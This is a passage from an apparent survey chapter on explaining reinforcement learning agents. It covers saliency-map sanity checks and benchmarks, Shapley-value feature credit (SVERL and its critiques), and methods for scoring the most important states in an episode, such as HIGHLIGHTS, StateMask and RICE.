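*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) describes the same problem for image classifiers, where blurred or noisy images lie far from the training data and bias the explanation. Some researchers now use a generative model to fill the removed region with plausible content. The map then depends on the generative model as well as the agent, and if that model replaced a ball with another ball, the map would hide the ball's importance.

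Tests of faithfulness can go wrong in the same way, because many of them also hide the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measure the effect. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the result, which also depends on the size of the hidden pieces and which output is measured. A map can therefore score well or badly because of how the network reacts to the replacement pixels.

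### Randomising the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomising the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

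Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. Such a map can look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the parts of the image that show the bird, but it is useless for finding a fault in the network.

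The experiments also show that people judge these maps badly by eye. Integrated gradients, another popular method, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The shape of the bird was still visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative had almost no correlation with the original once the top layers were random.

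Passing a randomization-based sanity check is weak evidence in a saliency map's favour. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a map of random noise passes easily because it changes every time. Failing is more informative, but the result can depend on the pictures used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the correct label.

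### Five methods on four Atari games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the weight-randomisation test and a faithfulness test to agents. They trained deep Q-networks on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders and took 1,000 frames from each game. They compared the blur method and SARFA with three methods from image classification. *Occlusion sensitivity* covers one square patch at a time with a plain colour. *RISE* covers many random parts of the frame at once and averages the effects. *LIME* divides the frame into segments, hides various combinations of them, and fits a simple weighted model to the agent's outputs.

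The maps generally depended on the agents' learned weights, but blur maps changed little when only the output layer was random. This layer turns the network's features into Q-values, so a map that hardly depends on it can't reveal much about why the agent preferred one action to another. Huber and colleagues traced the weakness to the formula, which adds up the changes for all actions. When they counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. LIME also did badly on one of the three similarity measures, but probably only because its segments have the same sharp edges whatever the network has learned.

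For the faithfulness test, they started with a frame in which every pixel was black or random. They then uncovered the original pixels 84 at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest, and recorded the output for the action that the agent had originally chosen. If the map is faithful, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues ran separate tests for the Q-value, which mostly reflects the situation, and for the advantage. These are some of the average areas for Pac-Man:

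| Map | Q-value, black start | Q-value, random start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
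| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches does very well if the test starts from a black frame, but worse than a random map if it starts from random pixels. With grey patches, the pattern is reversed. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and found none that did well in every version of the test. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat all the methods with their chosen settings when the test started from random pixels and measured advantage. The scores also vary greatly between frames (the 3.08 in the table has a standard deviation of 3.2), so small differences mean little.

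A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one particular kind of change, such as black patches, and a different kind may give a different map. The choice of method also depends on which output the researcher wants to explain, since SARFA was generally best for the advantage and occlusion was better for the Q-value. The other methods regularly highlighted the game's score, which is a good guide to the value of a state, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. Someone who relied on SARFA alone might have missed the Amidar agent's dependence on its score.

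All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows what the correct map for a trained agent looks like. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a system where the correct answer is known. They rewrote the Atari console as a program that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games and lets researchers calculate gradients through it. Because every operation in the console is known, researchers can compare an explanation of, say, how the joystick affects the screen with what the machine does. This could expose bad methods, but it would not show that a good method also works on agents, because the console is not a trained network.

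### Adding up saliency over objects

Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism but think saliency maps can still be good evidence as part of a controlled experiment. They add up saliency over objects, follow agents through training, compare groups of agents trained under different conditions, check the results against behaviour, and repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods.

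Their main measurements use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network. For an object o, they calculate

h(o) = average over frames of Σ Rₖ × Rₖ(o), summing over units k

Each k is a unit in the last hidden layer, and the sum covers the units that together hold 90% of that layer's relevance. Rₖ is the unit's relevance to the output, and Rₖ(o) is the relevance that reaches the object's pixels when the calculation starts from that unit alone. An object scores highly if it feeds the units the output relies on. The researchers use the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the scores must come from the network's weights, whereas an edge detector's scores would stay the same.

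Beylier and colleagues trained ten Atari agents with each of four learning algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted relevance from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before their performance had noticeably improved. Agents that learned Q-values later shifted relevance back to the bricks, and these were the agents that failed when the researchers recoloured the bricks.

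One possible cause is the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience that Q-value agents learn from repeatedly. The bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents with large buffers and about 25% in agents with small ones. In one of the two Q-value algorithms, agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was less clear in the other algorithm, and there were only three agents for each buffer size.

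This is a good answer to the complaint that claims from saliency maps go untested. The brick scores predicted which agents would fail, and recolouring parts of the screen with little relevance served as a control. But recolouring changes only how the game looks, so it shows that these agents needed the bricks to look familiar, but not whether they used them to aim, to keep track of progress or for something else.

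The researchers also built three versions of Pong. One had the usual single ball, and another added a second ball that earned nothing. In the third, the agent gained a point for every hit of the second ball and lost one for every miss. Agents gave more relevance to the first ball when the second was worthless, and more to the second when it earned points. The two groups' profiles were almost completely separate, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1.

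The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes played it, a habit that their scores would not have revealed. This evidence is stronger than that from the recolouring test because the researchers changed the rewards and checked what the agents did.

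In one task, a simulated human arm used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Early in training, when most of the reward came from reaching the joystick, relevance shifted towards inputs about the arm's own position. It then shifted to visual inputs once the reward depended on parking the car.

The result for the button-pressing task is weaker than it first appears. Agents trained with moving buttons relied more on seeing them than agents trained with fixed buttons did, but their average score was only −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button agents. They may have relied more on the buttons partly because they had not mastered the task. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive. A more direct experiment would be to train agents with fixed buttons and then move the buttons.

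The other main results held across four saliency methods, although the shares of saliency differed. In the two-ball experiments, more than 60% of the saliency in gradient and blur maps fell on the background. This suggests that the ranking of objects, and how it changes, is more reliable than any particular percentage.

Measuring whole objects makes the maps less open to subjective interpretation, but someone still has to choose the objects, and the totals leave out where things are and how they relate. A tunnel would count as part of the bricks, so the Breakout scores could not show whether an agent recognises tunnels in general or only in one place. The distance between the player and an enemy is not an object, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can hide such relations. For the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied, this approach might give the opponent's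 paddle a high score without showing that the agents used the paddle to find the ball.

The work by Beylier and colleagues doesn't address the Amidar result, in which saliency barely changed while the agent's performance collapsed. They mostly compare groups of agents that learned in different ways. They don't show that a single trained agent's scores would change when it starts to fail, and someone using saliency to monitor an agent would need that evidence.

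## Can credit be divided among features by fixed rules?

The Shapley value takes every combination of features into account, unlike methods that hide one feature at a time. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its players when some combinations of players earn more than others. For an agent, the players are the features of its state, and the earnings are a number that depends on those features, such as the probability of an action.

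### Averaging over orders

Suppose a robot goes through a gate only if a light is green and the gate is open. Each condition is true half the time, independently of the other. Both are true now, so the robot goes through.

An observer who knows neither feature would put the probability of going at 0.25. Learning one of them raises it to 0.5, and learning both raises it to 1. The feature that becomes known first therefore adds 0.25, and the other adds 0.5. Since neither order is more correct than the other, the Shapley value is the average over both:

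| Order in which features become known | Light adds | Gate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then gate | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gate, then light | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Hiding one feature at a time would instead give each a score of 0.5, for a total of 1, although the probability rose by only 0.75. For a robot that goes if either condition holds, the scores are too low, because hiding one feature changes nothing and both score zero. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.125, because whichever becomes known first raises the probability from 0.75 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

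Credit can also be negative. If the light is green but the gate is closed, the first robot waits. The light's contribution to the probability of going is then +0.125 and the gate's is −0.375.

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], summing over all sets C of features without i

Here v(C) is the number we want to explain when only the features in C are known. Game theorists call v the *characteristic function*. The factorials give the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in C come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half.

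Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the difference between the value with all features known and the value with none known, which is 0.75 for the robot. *Symmetry* requires equal credit for two features that add the same amount to every set of other features. *Nullity* requires zero credit for a feature that never adds anything. *Linearity* applies to combined games. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, each feature's credit must be the average of its credits under the two.

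In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties make a majority. Whichever party joins second gives the coalition its majority, so each party gets a third of the credit, even the one with 2 seats.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The axioms determine how to divide credit for a given characteristic function v, but not which v to use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) points out that researchers had applied Shapley values to agents' policies and value functions without working out what the results meant. It presents its own framework, SVERL (Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) presents a fuller version, which distinguishes three things to explain and gives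 each its own characteristic function.

*Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes a given action. v(C) is the average of this probability over all states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. If the robot's light is green and the gate is unknown, half of the matching states have an open gate, so v is 0.5.

*Outcomes* are what the agent's actions lead to, in particular its return. Here, v(C) is the return the agent would get if it saw only the features in C whenever it was in this state, but saw all features in every other state. When it sees only the features in C, it chooses actions with the averaged probabilities just described.

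*Predictions* are estimates of the return, made by the agent's value network or by an observer. v(C) is the average estimate over the matching states. Hiding a feature changes the information available for the prediction, but the agent still acts on full information.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, an arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second junction, where the arrow points left and the distance is 2 miles. It turns left and arrives. The car receives a reward of −1 for each turn and +10 for arriving. Turning left at the first junction would have been just as quick, but turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map.

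| Junction | What is explained | Nothing known | Arrow, distance or both known | Credit to arrow | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Return predicted | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return obtained | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
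| Second | Return predicted | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally good. It does lower the predicted return, because it shows that the car is still far away.

A feature can help the agent and still lower the prediction. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code is AB. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue helps the agent choose its next guess, so the clue gets positive credit for behaviour and outcome. It gets negative credit for the prediction, because it leaves two possible codes and a clue of zero would have left one.

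### Credit for a prediction is not credit for performance

Before SVERL, several groups had applied Shapley values to value functions, for example to explain agents that control power grids in an emergency. Beechey and colleagues use a tiny gridworld to show why the results don't measure each feature's contribution to performance, even though a value is an expected return.

The grid is two cells wide and three cells high, with exits along the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching an exit adds 10. Going up is the best action in every cell, so the agent would act the same way without information about its position. The Q-value of going up is 8 in the two bottom cells and 9 in the two middle cells. If the agent spends equal time in all four, the average is 8.5.

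When the agent is in the bottom left-hand cell, learning the row lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the column is already known. Learning the column changes nothing. The row therefore gets −0.5 and the column gets 0. The agent would obtain a return of 8 with or without knowing its row, and SVERL's credits for the outcome are zero for both features. Reading the −0.5 as a contribution to performance would wrongly suggest that the agent does worse because it knows its row.

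Tic-tac-toe shows the opposite error. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every state has a value of zero. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Shapley values for the value function are zero for all nine squares, because no square helps predict a result that never varies. SVERL's outcome credits are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block and could then lose.

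Outcome credits can also show that a feature is harmful on its own. In another of the grids, the agent should go right in one cell and up in all the others it visits. In the cell next to the one where it should go right, it obtains 6.83 if it knows nothing, 7 if it knows its column and 6.5 if it knows only its row. Knowing only the row makes the agent more likely to mistake its cell for the neighbouring one and bump into a wall. The column's credit is +0.33 and the row's is −0.17.

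Each of these credits applies to a single state, and averaging them does not always give a useful summary. For behaviour and predictions, the average over the states the agent visits is always zero. In the road-sign example, the arrow's credit for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. For a global view of performance, the method in the 2023 paper hides features in every state rather than just one. In the grid with the exceptional cell, this gives the column a credit of 1.43 and the row a credit of 0.64. Rachum and colleagues propose adapting this method, among others, to recurring behaviours by replacing the return with a behaviour measure.

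### The cost of trying every combination

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so 16 features have 65,536 sets and 36 have about 69 billion. An exact calculation must also average over the states for each set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Beechey and colleagues place the practical limit near a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states.

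Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train neural networks to estimate the values, a method they call FastSVERL. It needs two networks to explain behaviour.

The first network estimates v. It receives a state in which a special value replaces some features, and it learns to predict the action probability that the agent's policy gives for the complete state. For our robot, with a green light and an unknown gate, that probability is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which is the value of v that the formula requires.

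The second network outputs one credit per feature. Training adjusts the network so that the credits in each set C sum as closely as possible to v(C) − v(nothing known). Adding the same amount to every feature's credit then gives the correct total. For the robot, each feature alone raises the probability by 0.25, so the network outputs 0.25 for each. The total should be 0.75, and dividing the missing 0.25 equally brings each credit to 0.375. Once trained, the network gives the credits for any state in a single pass. Crediting features for outcomes requires another network, which estimates the return for every combination of state and known features.

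In a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, all the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01. An error at that limit would put a typical credit off by 0.1, which is not negligible for a credit of 0.375. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second. The approximation also worked for behaviour and predictions in a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states.

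Beechey and Şimşek then trained the behaviour networks on much larger versions:

| Features | States (at least) | Training updates, first network | Training updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

In Mastermind, the number of updates before the networks stopped improving hardly changes, even though the exact calculation grows very fast. Nobody can compute the exact values to check the networks' accuracy, and a low error in the second network only shows that it agrees with the first. In a separate test on simpler grids, where training continued until the error reached a fixed level, the number of updates rose with the number of states and depended little on the number of features. The number may stay flat in Mastermind because the agent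 visits only a small part of the game, or because the networks stop improving before they are accurate.

Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with the action probability from one randomly chosen state that matched the known features. This halved the training time, and in the smallest game it was as accurate as training with exact values of v. However, matching states are difficult to find when the features are continuous sensor readings, which almost never repeat exactly. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a key challenge for the whole method.

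Using fewer features also reduces the computation. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses Atari frames into 16 numbers with a neural network and divides the credit among those, using SVERL's definition of v for behaviour. This makes the calculation manageable, but the numbers have no names. A user who sees a large credit for one of them can't tell whether the agent reacted to a ghost or a pellet until someone works out what the number represents.

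### When features carry the same information

In the road-sign example, the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. SVERL nevertheless gives the two equal credit for the car's behaviour because of how it treats unknown features. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always appears with a right-hand arrow, so anyone who knows the distance can work out the arrow and the turn.

This is the *conditional* treatment, which fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. The *marginal* treatment draws the unknown features from the agent's general experience, whatever the known ones are. The distance then reveals nothing about the arrow, and the credit for turning right at the first junction changes:

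| Treatment of unknown features | Nothing known | Arrow only | Distance only | Both | Credit to arrow | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both rows satisfy all four axioms. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) observes that many versions of the Shapley value exist despite the proof that it is unique. The popular software package SHAP uses the marginal treatment. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a typical use, in which engineers plot each feature's credit against the feature's value to check that an agent controlling industrial air compressors has learned something physically plausible.

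Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional treatment for two reasons. The marginal one depends on the agent's response to combinations that never occur, such as a left-hand arrow with 10 miles, and this response may be meaningless. They also argue that few features have no influence at all, since neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. They accept that the choice may depend on the user, who has to understand the assumptions behind it.

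The second reason is less persuasive when an agent relies on one feature far more than on another. For the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, conditional Shapley values would probably give the paddle and ball similar credit and so hide the fault. Marginal values would reveal it better, but computing them would involve showing the agent some very unusual frames.

Conditional credit also depends on how the designer describes the state. If the car received the arrow twice, as two separate features, all three features would be equally informative and each would get 0.167. The distance would lose a third of its credit even though nothing about the car or the road had changed.

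Beechey and colleagues suggest using causal knowledge, as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) does for other models. If one feature causes another, the credit goes to the cause instead of being shared. This might suit someone who wants to know what in the environment led to an action. In Pong, however, the ball causes the paddle's movements, so the ball would get the credit even though the agent was responding to the paddle.

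### Fair shares and causes

Some critics object to the idea of explaining a decision by dividing credit among features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic set-up does not match what people want from an explanation, and advises against using it except in narrow settings where the result has a clear meaning.

Other critics have proved that the credits can conflict with a logical notion of relevance, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output. For example, the robot described earlier goes if the light is green or the gate is open. When the light is green and the gate is closed, the light alone guarantees that the robot goes, so the gate is irrelevant. But the gate's Shapley value is −0.125, and the light's is 0.375.

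The gate's credit is defensible, because a closed gate makes the robot less likely to go when we don't know about the light. Other cases are harder to accept. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get no credit, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the average includes some sets of features that should not count. These results concern functions in general rather than trained agents, so they don't show how often such reversals occur in practice.

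Beechey and colleagues agree that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. A credit measures how much a feature contributed under the chosen definition of v, and any explanation of why it contributed is a hypothesis that needs testing. In their Minesweeper example, two unopened squares with mines had negative credit for the outcome. They suspected that seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it, so they calculated each unopened square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. All of these contributions were positive, which supports the hypothesis. However, the check also uses Shapley values, so any fault in how they treat unknown features would affect it too.

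Beechey and colleagues made an error that shows how easily such accounts can go wrong. In the 2023 paper, they explained why a simulated taxi's vertical position contributed more to its return than its horizontal position, with an argument about penalties for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In the 2025 paper, they report that the two contributions had been accidentally swapped. They say the argument was not entirely incorrect but considered only some of the feature combinations over which a Shapley value averages.

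## Which moments in an episode mattered most?

Saliency maps and Shapley values explain an agent's response to a single state. An episode can contain thousands of states, and in most of them the agent's choice makes little difference. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway. With no other traffic nearby, the car can speed up or slow down slightly without consequence, but if a car in front brakes hard, it must brake at once. *State importance* measures how much the agent's decision in a state affects its return. People can use it to choose which scenes to watch, and developers can use it to choose where to restart training. Researchers define it in several ways, and two definitions can rank the same pair of states in opposite orders.

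### Video highlights

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

A state's importance is the return the agent estimates it would lose by taking the worst action there once and then going back to its policy. In the grid with a firm floor, the importance of E is 0.9 − (−1) = 1.9, because one wrong move ends in the pit. The importance of D is about 0.15, because a wrong move there only delays reaching the goal.

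Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, uses this score to make a short video of an agent's play. For Ms. Pac-Man agents, it ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each:

1. The agent plays as usual, and the program keeps the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. At each step, the program calculates the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the program adds one for this state. If the summary is full, the new state must be more important than the least important state in it, and its clip then replaces that one.
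4. Ten steps later, the program saves the 40 states in memory as the clip, so viewers see what led up to the important state and what followed.
5. The program considers no new state until 50 steps have passed, which prevents overlapping clips.

The program needs only a single pass and little memory, so it can run while the agent is still training. But under the last rule, a state that barely qualifies can exclude a far more important one 20 steps later.

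If the most important states are all alike, the clips will be alike too. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of the algorithm, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Suppose a summary has room for two clips, one where the agent escapes from a ghost (importance 90) and one where it eats a power pellet (importance 40). The agent then escapes from another ghost, with importance 60. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet clip, since 60 is more than 40. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the two escapes and keep both existing clips, since 60 is less than 90.

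Both kinds of summary helped people pick the better of two agents more often than random clips did, but a viewer still has to work out the policy from a few scenes. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) cites experiments in which people's idea of a policy depended heavily on which examples they watched. Its alternative is to convert 50 episodes into text and have a language model summarize the agent's habits. Nobody has to choose the moments, but the language model may describe habits that the agent doesn't have.

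Estimation error can also inflate the best-to-worst gap. A trained agent rarely tries the worst action, so its estimate of that action's Q-value may be poor. Suppose the true Q-values in a state are all equal, but each learned value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected gap is then about 2.1 with four actions and 3.6 with the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick, even though the choice of action makes no difference. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score may make little sense when there are many actions, since the agent would never consider the worst one.

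### States where the policy is nearly certain

Huang and colleagues call a state *critical* if the agent greatly prefers a few actions to all the others. One sign of this is a low entropy of the policy:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summing over all actions a

A state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action probabilities is below a chosen threshold. With three actions, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while equal probabilities give 1.10.

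A policy's certainty can identify critical states only if the agent has a reason to be uncertain elsewhere. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is almost certain everywhere, which would make every state critical. Huang and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus to the reward in proportion to the policy's entropy. The agent learns to act randomly where its choice hardly affects the return, and purposefully where randomness would lower the return by more than the bonus adds.

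But an agent can earn the bonus without behaving randomly. If the simulator caps steering commands at a maximum, the policy can spread its commands widely beyond that limit, and the car will still make the same sharp turn each time. Huang and colleagues found a second definition more reliable, in which a state is critical if its best Q-value exceeds its average Q-value by more than a threshold.

Huang and colleagues tried this on two policies for a simulated highway. They ran each policy for 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10% of states, sorted these into ten clusters and picked the most critical state from each. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for only 3,000, but they crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640. Their critical states differed more clearly. The better policy's all looked reasonable, but the other's included at least two false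 alarms, where the car's next move was not really critical. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy whose critical states make no sense will fail in situations outside its training, even if it performs well within it, but they leave this as an open question.

### Replacing actions with random ones

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find important states without using the agent's Q-values or changing how it is trained. They train a second network, the mask network, which decides at each step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action instead. The agent's own policy stays fixed. The mask network tries to randomise many steps while keeping the expected return η the same:

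minimise |η(agent with random actions) − η(agent)|

Training also requires a minimum share of random actions, because otherwise the mask network could succeed by never randomising anything. A state's importance is the probability that the mask network leaves the agent's action alone. In Pong, the agent can move its paddle at random for several steps after hitting the ball, but not when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

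Across ten games, the returns with and without the random actions differed by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. The mask network had therefore found many steps where the agent's choice made little difference to the result.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the objective. They assume that a random action is never better, on average, than following the agent's policy. Random actions can then only lower the return, so the mask network can simply maximise it, with a small bonus α for every step it randomises:

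R′ = R + αm, where m is 1 for a random action and 0 otherwise

Randomising a step is then worthwhile if it lowers expected return by less than α. This cut the average training time by 16.8%, and the explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's.

The assumption that random actions don't raise the return is doubtful in the states a developer most needs to find. If an agent steers straight at a wall, a random action is probably an improvement. The RICE objective would encourage the mask network to randomise that step, which marks it as unimportant. StateMask's objective instead penalises any change in the return, including an increase. The StateMask paper also tested an objective that maximised the return, and its explanations were less faithful for poorly trained agents.

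### Two states, five scores

Consider two states, each with three actions. The Q-values are 10, 9 and −50 in the first state and 10, 2 and 2 in the second. The agent takes the best action in both. To calculate the entropy, we assume that the agent's action probabilities are the softmax of the Q-values.

| Score | Q-values 10, 9, −50 | Q-values 10, 2, 2 | More important state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) | 60 | 8 | First |
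| Best minus average (Huang and colleagues) | 20.3 | 5.3 | First |
| Best minus average of the other actions (one random replacement) | 30.5 | 8 | First |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 8 | Second |
| Entropy, where low means important (Huang and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.006 | Second |

In the first state, one of the three actions is disastrous, but any competent agent avoids it, and the choice between the other two hardly matters. In the second state, only one action is good, but the others aren't disastrous.

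The best-to-worst gap is useful for someone who wants to know how much damage a malfunction could do. For someone comparing two competent agents, the gap between the best and second-best actions may be more useful, because it shows where a plausible alternative would have been much worse. But that gap is zero whenever two buttons both perform the best action. Huang and colleagues offer entropy and the best-to-average gap as two ways to find the same critical states, but in this case they lead to opposite conclusions.

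### Randomising the steps that a method selects

Researchers test the faithfulness of these scores by interfering with the agent at the steps that a method ranks highest. They find the stretch of an episode with the highest average importance, let the agent play normally up to that point, force it to act randomly until the stretch ends, and then let it finish the episode. The more the return changes, the better the method has chosen. RICE gives the formula as

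fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the average change in return, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the episode. The second term corrects for length, because a long stretch of random actions would change the return wherever it occurred. The score is zero when d/d_max equals l/L. If randomising 10% of an episode causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.61.

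Cheng, Wu and colleagues tested StateMask on 500 episodes per game, with stretches covering 10% to 40% of each episode. In every game, it had higher fidelity than EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded episodes, and than two scores based on the agent's value estimates. They also attacked agents at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The Pong agent's win rate fell by 84.9 percentage points using StateMask's rankings, 63.0 using EDGE's, 36.2 using the gap between the best and average value estimates, and 0.4 using the state value V.

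StateMask attributes the score based on state value (V) alone to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both of their methods use gaps between Q-values. A high V means only that the agent's prospects are good, whatever it does next, so the score's poor result in Pong is unsurprising and is not evidence about HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's method. The gap between the best and average Q-values is a fairer baseline.

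The test also favours StateMask because it uses the same intervention that the mask network learned from, much as Huber and colleagues' black-frame tests favoured saliency maps made with black patches. A test that used slightly wrong actions, or the second-best action, might rank the methods differently.

StateMask and RICE both need a simulator in which random actions do no harm. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) instead uses videos with no record of the actions. A network learns to predict the return from a video, and masking parts of the video then shows which states the prediction depends on. A state can predict the return without being a turning point, though. For example, a frame of a robot lying on the ground strongly suggests a low return, but the important mistake came earlier.

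### Restarting training from important steps

If a method finds the steps that decide an episode, more practice at those steps should improve the agent. Cheng, Wu and colleagues replayed episodes up to the start of the most critical stretch and resumed training from there. In the four games reported in the main paper, winning rates rose by 0.47 to 2.42 percentage points, more than with any rival method.

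Practising only from critical states can make an agent worse at everything else. *RICE* therefore starts some episodes from a critical state and the rest from the ordinary beginning, and adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It did best when between a quarter and half of the episodes started from critical states. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure with randomly chosen states from the agent's episodes. The table shows the average reward after retraining on four simulated robots and a driving task:

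| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical starts only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |

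RICE with critical states did best on every task, but on the four robots most of the improvement did not come from the explanation. Hopper, a one-legged robot that learns to hop forward, gained 104 points with critical states and 90 with random ones, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Across the four robots, the choice of critical states accounts for only about 6% to 14% of the gain. Driving is the clear exception, with a gain of 6.7 points from critical states and only 1.4 from random ones.

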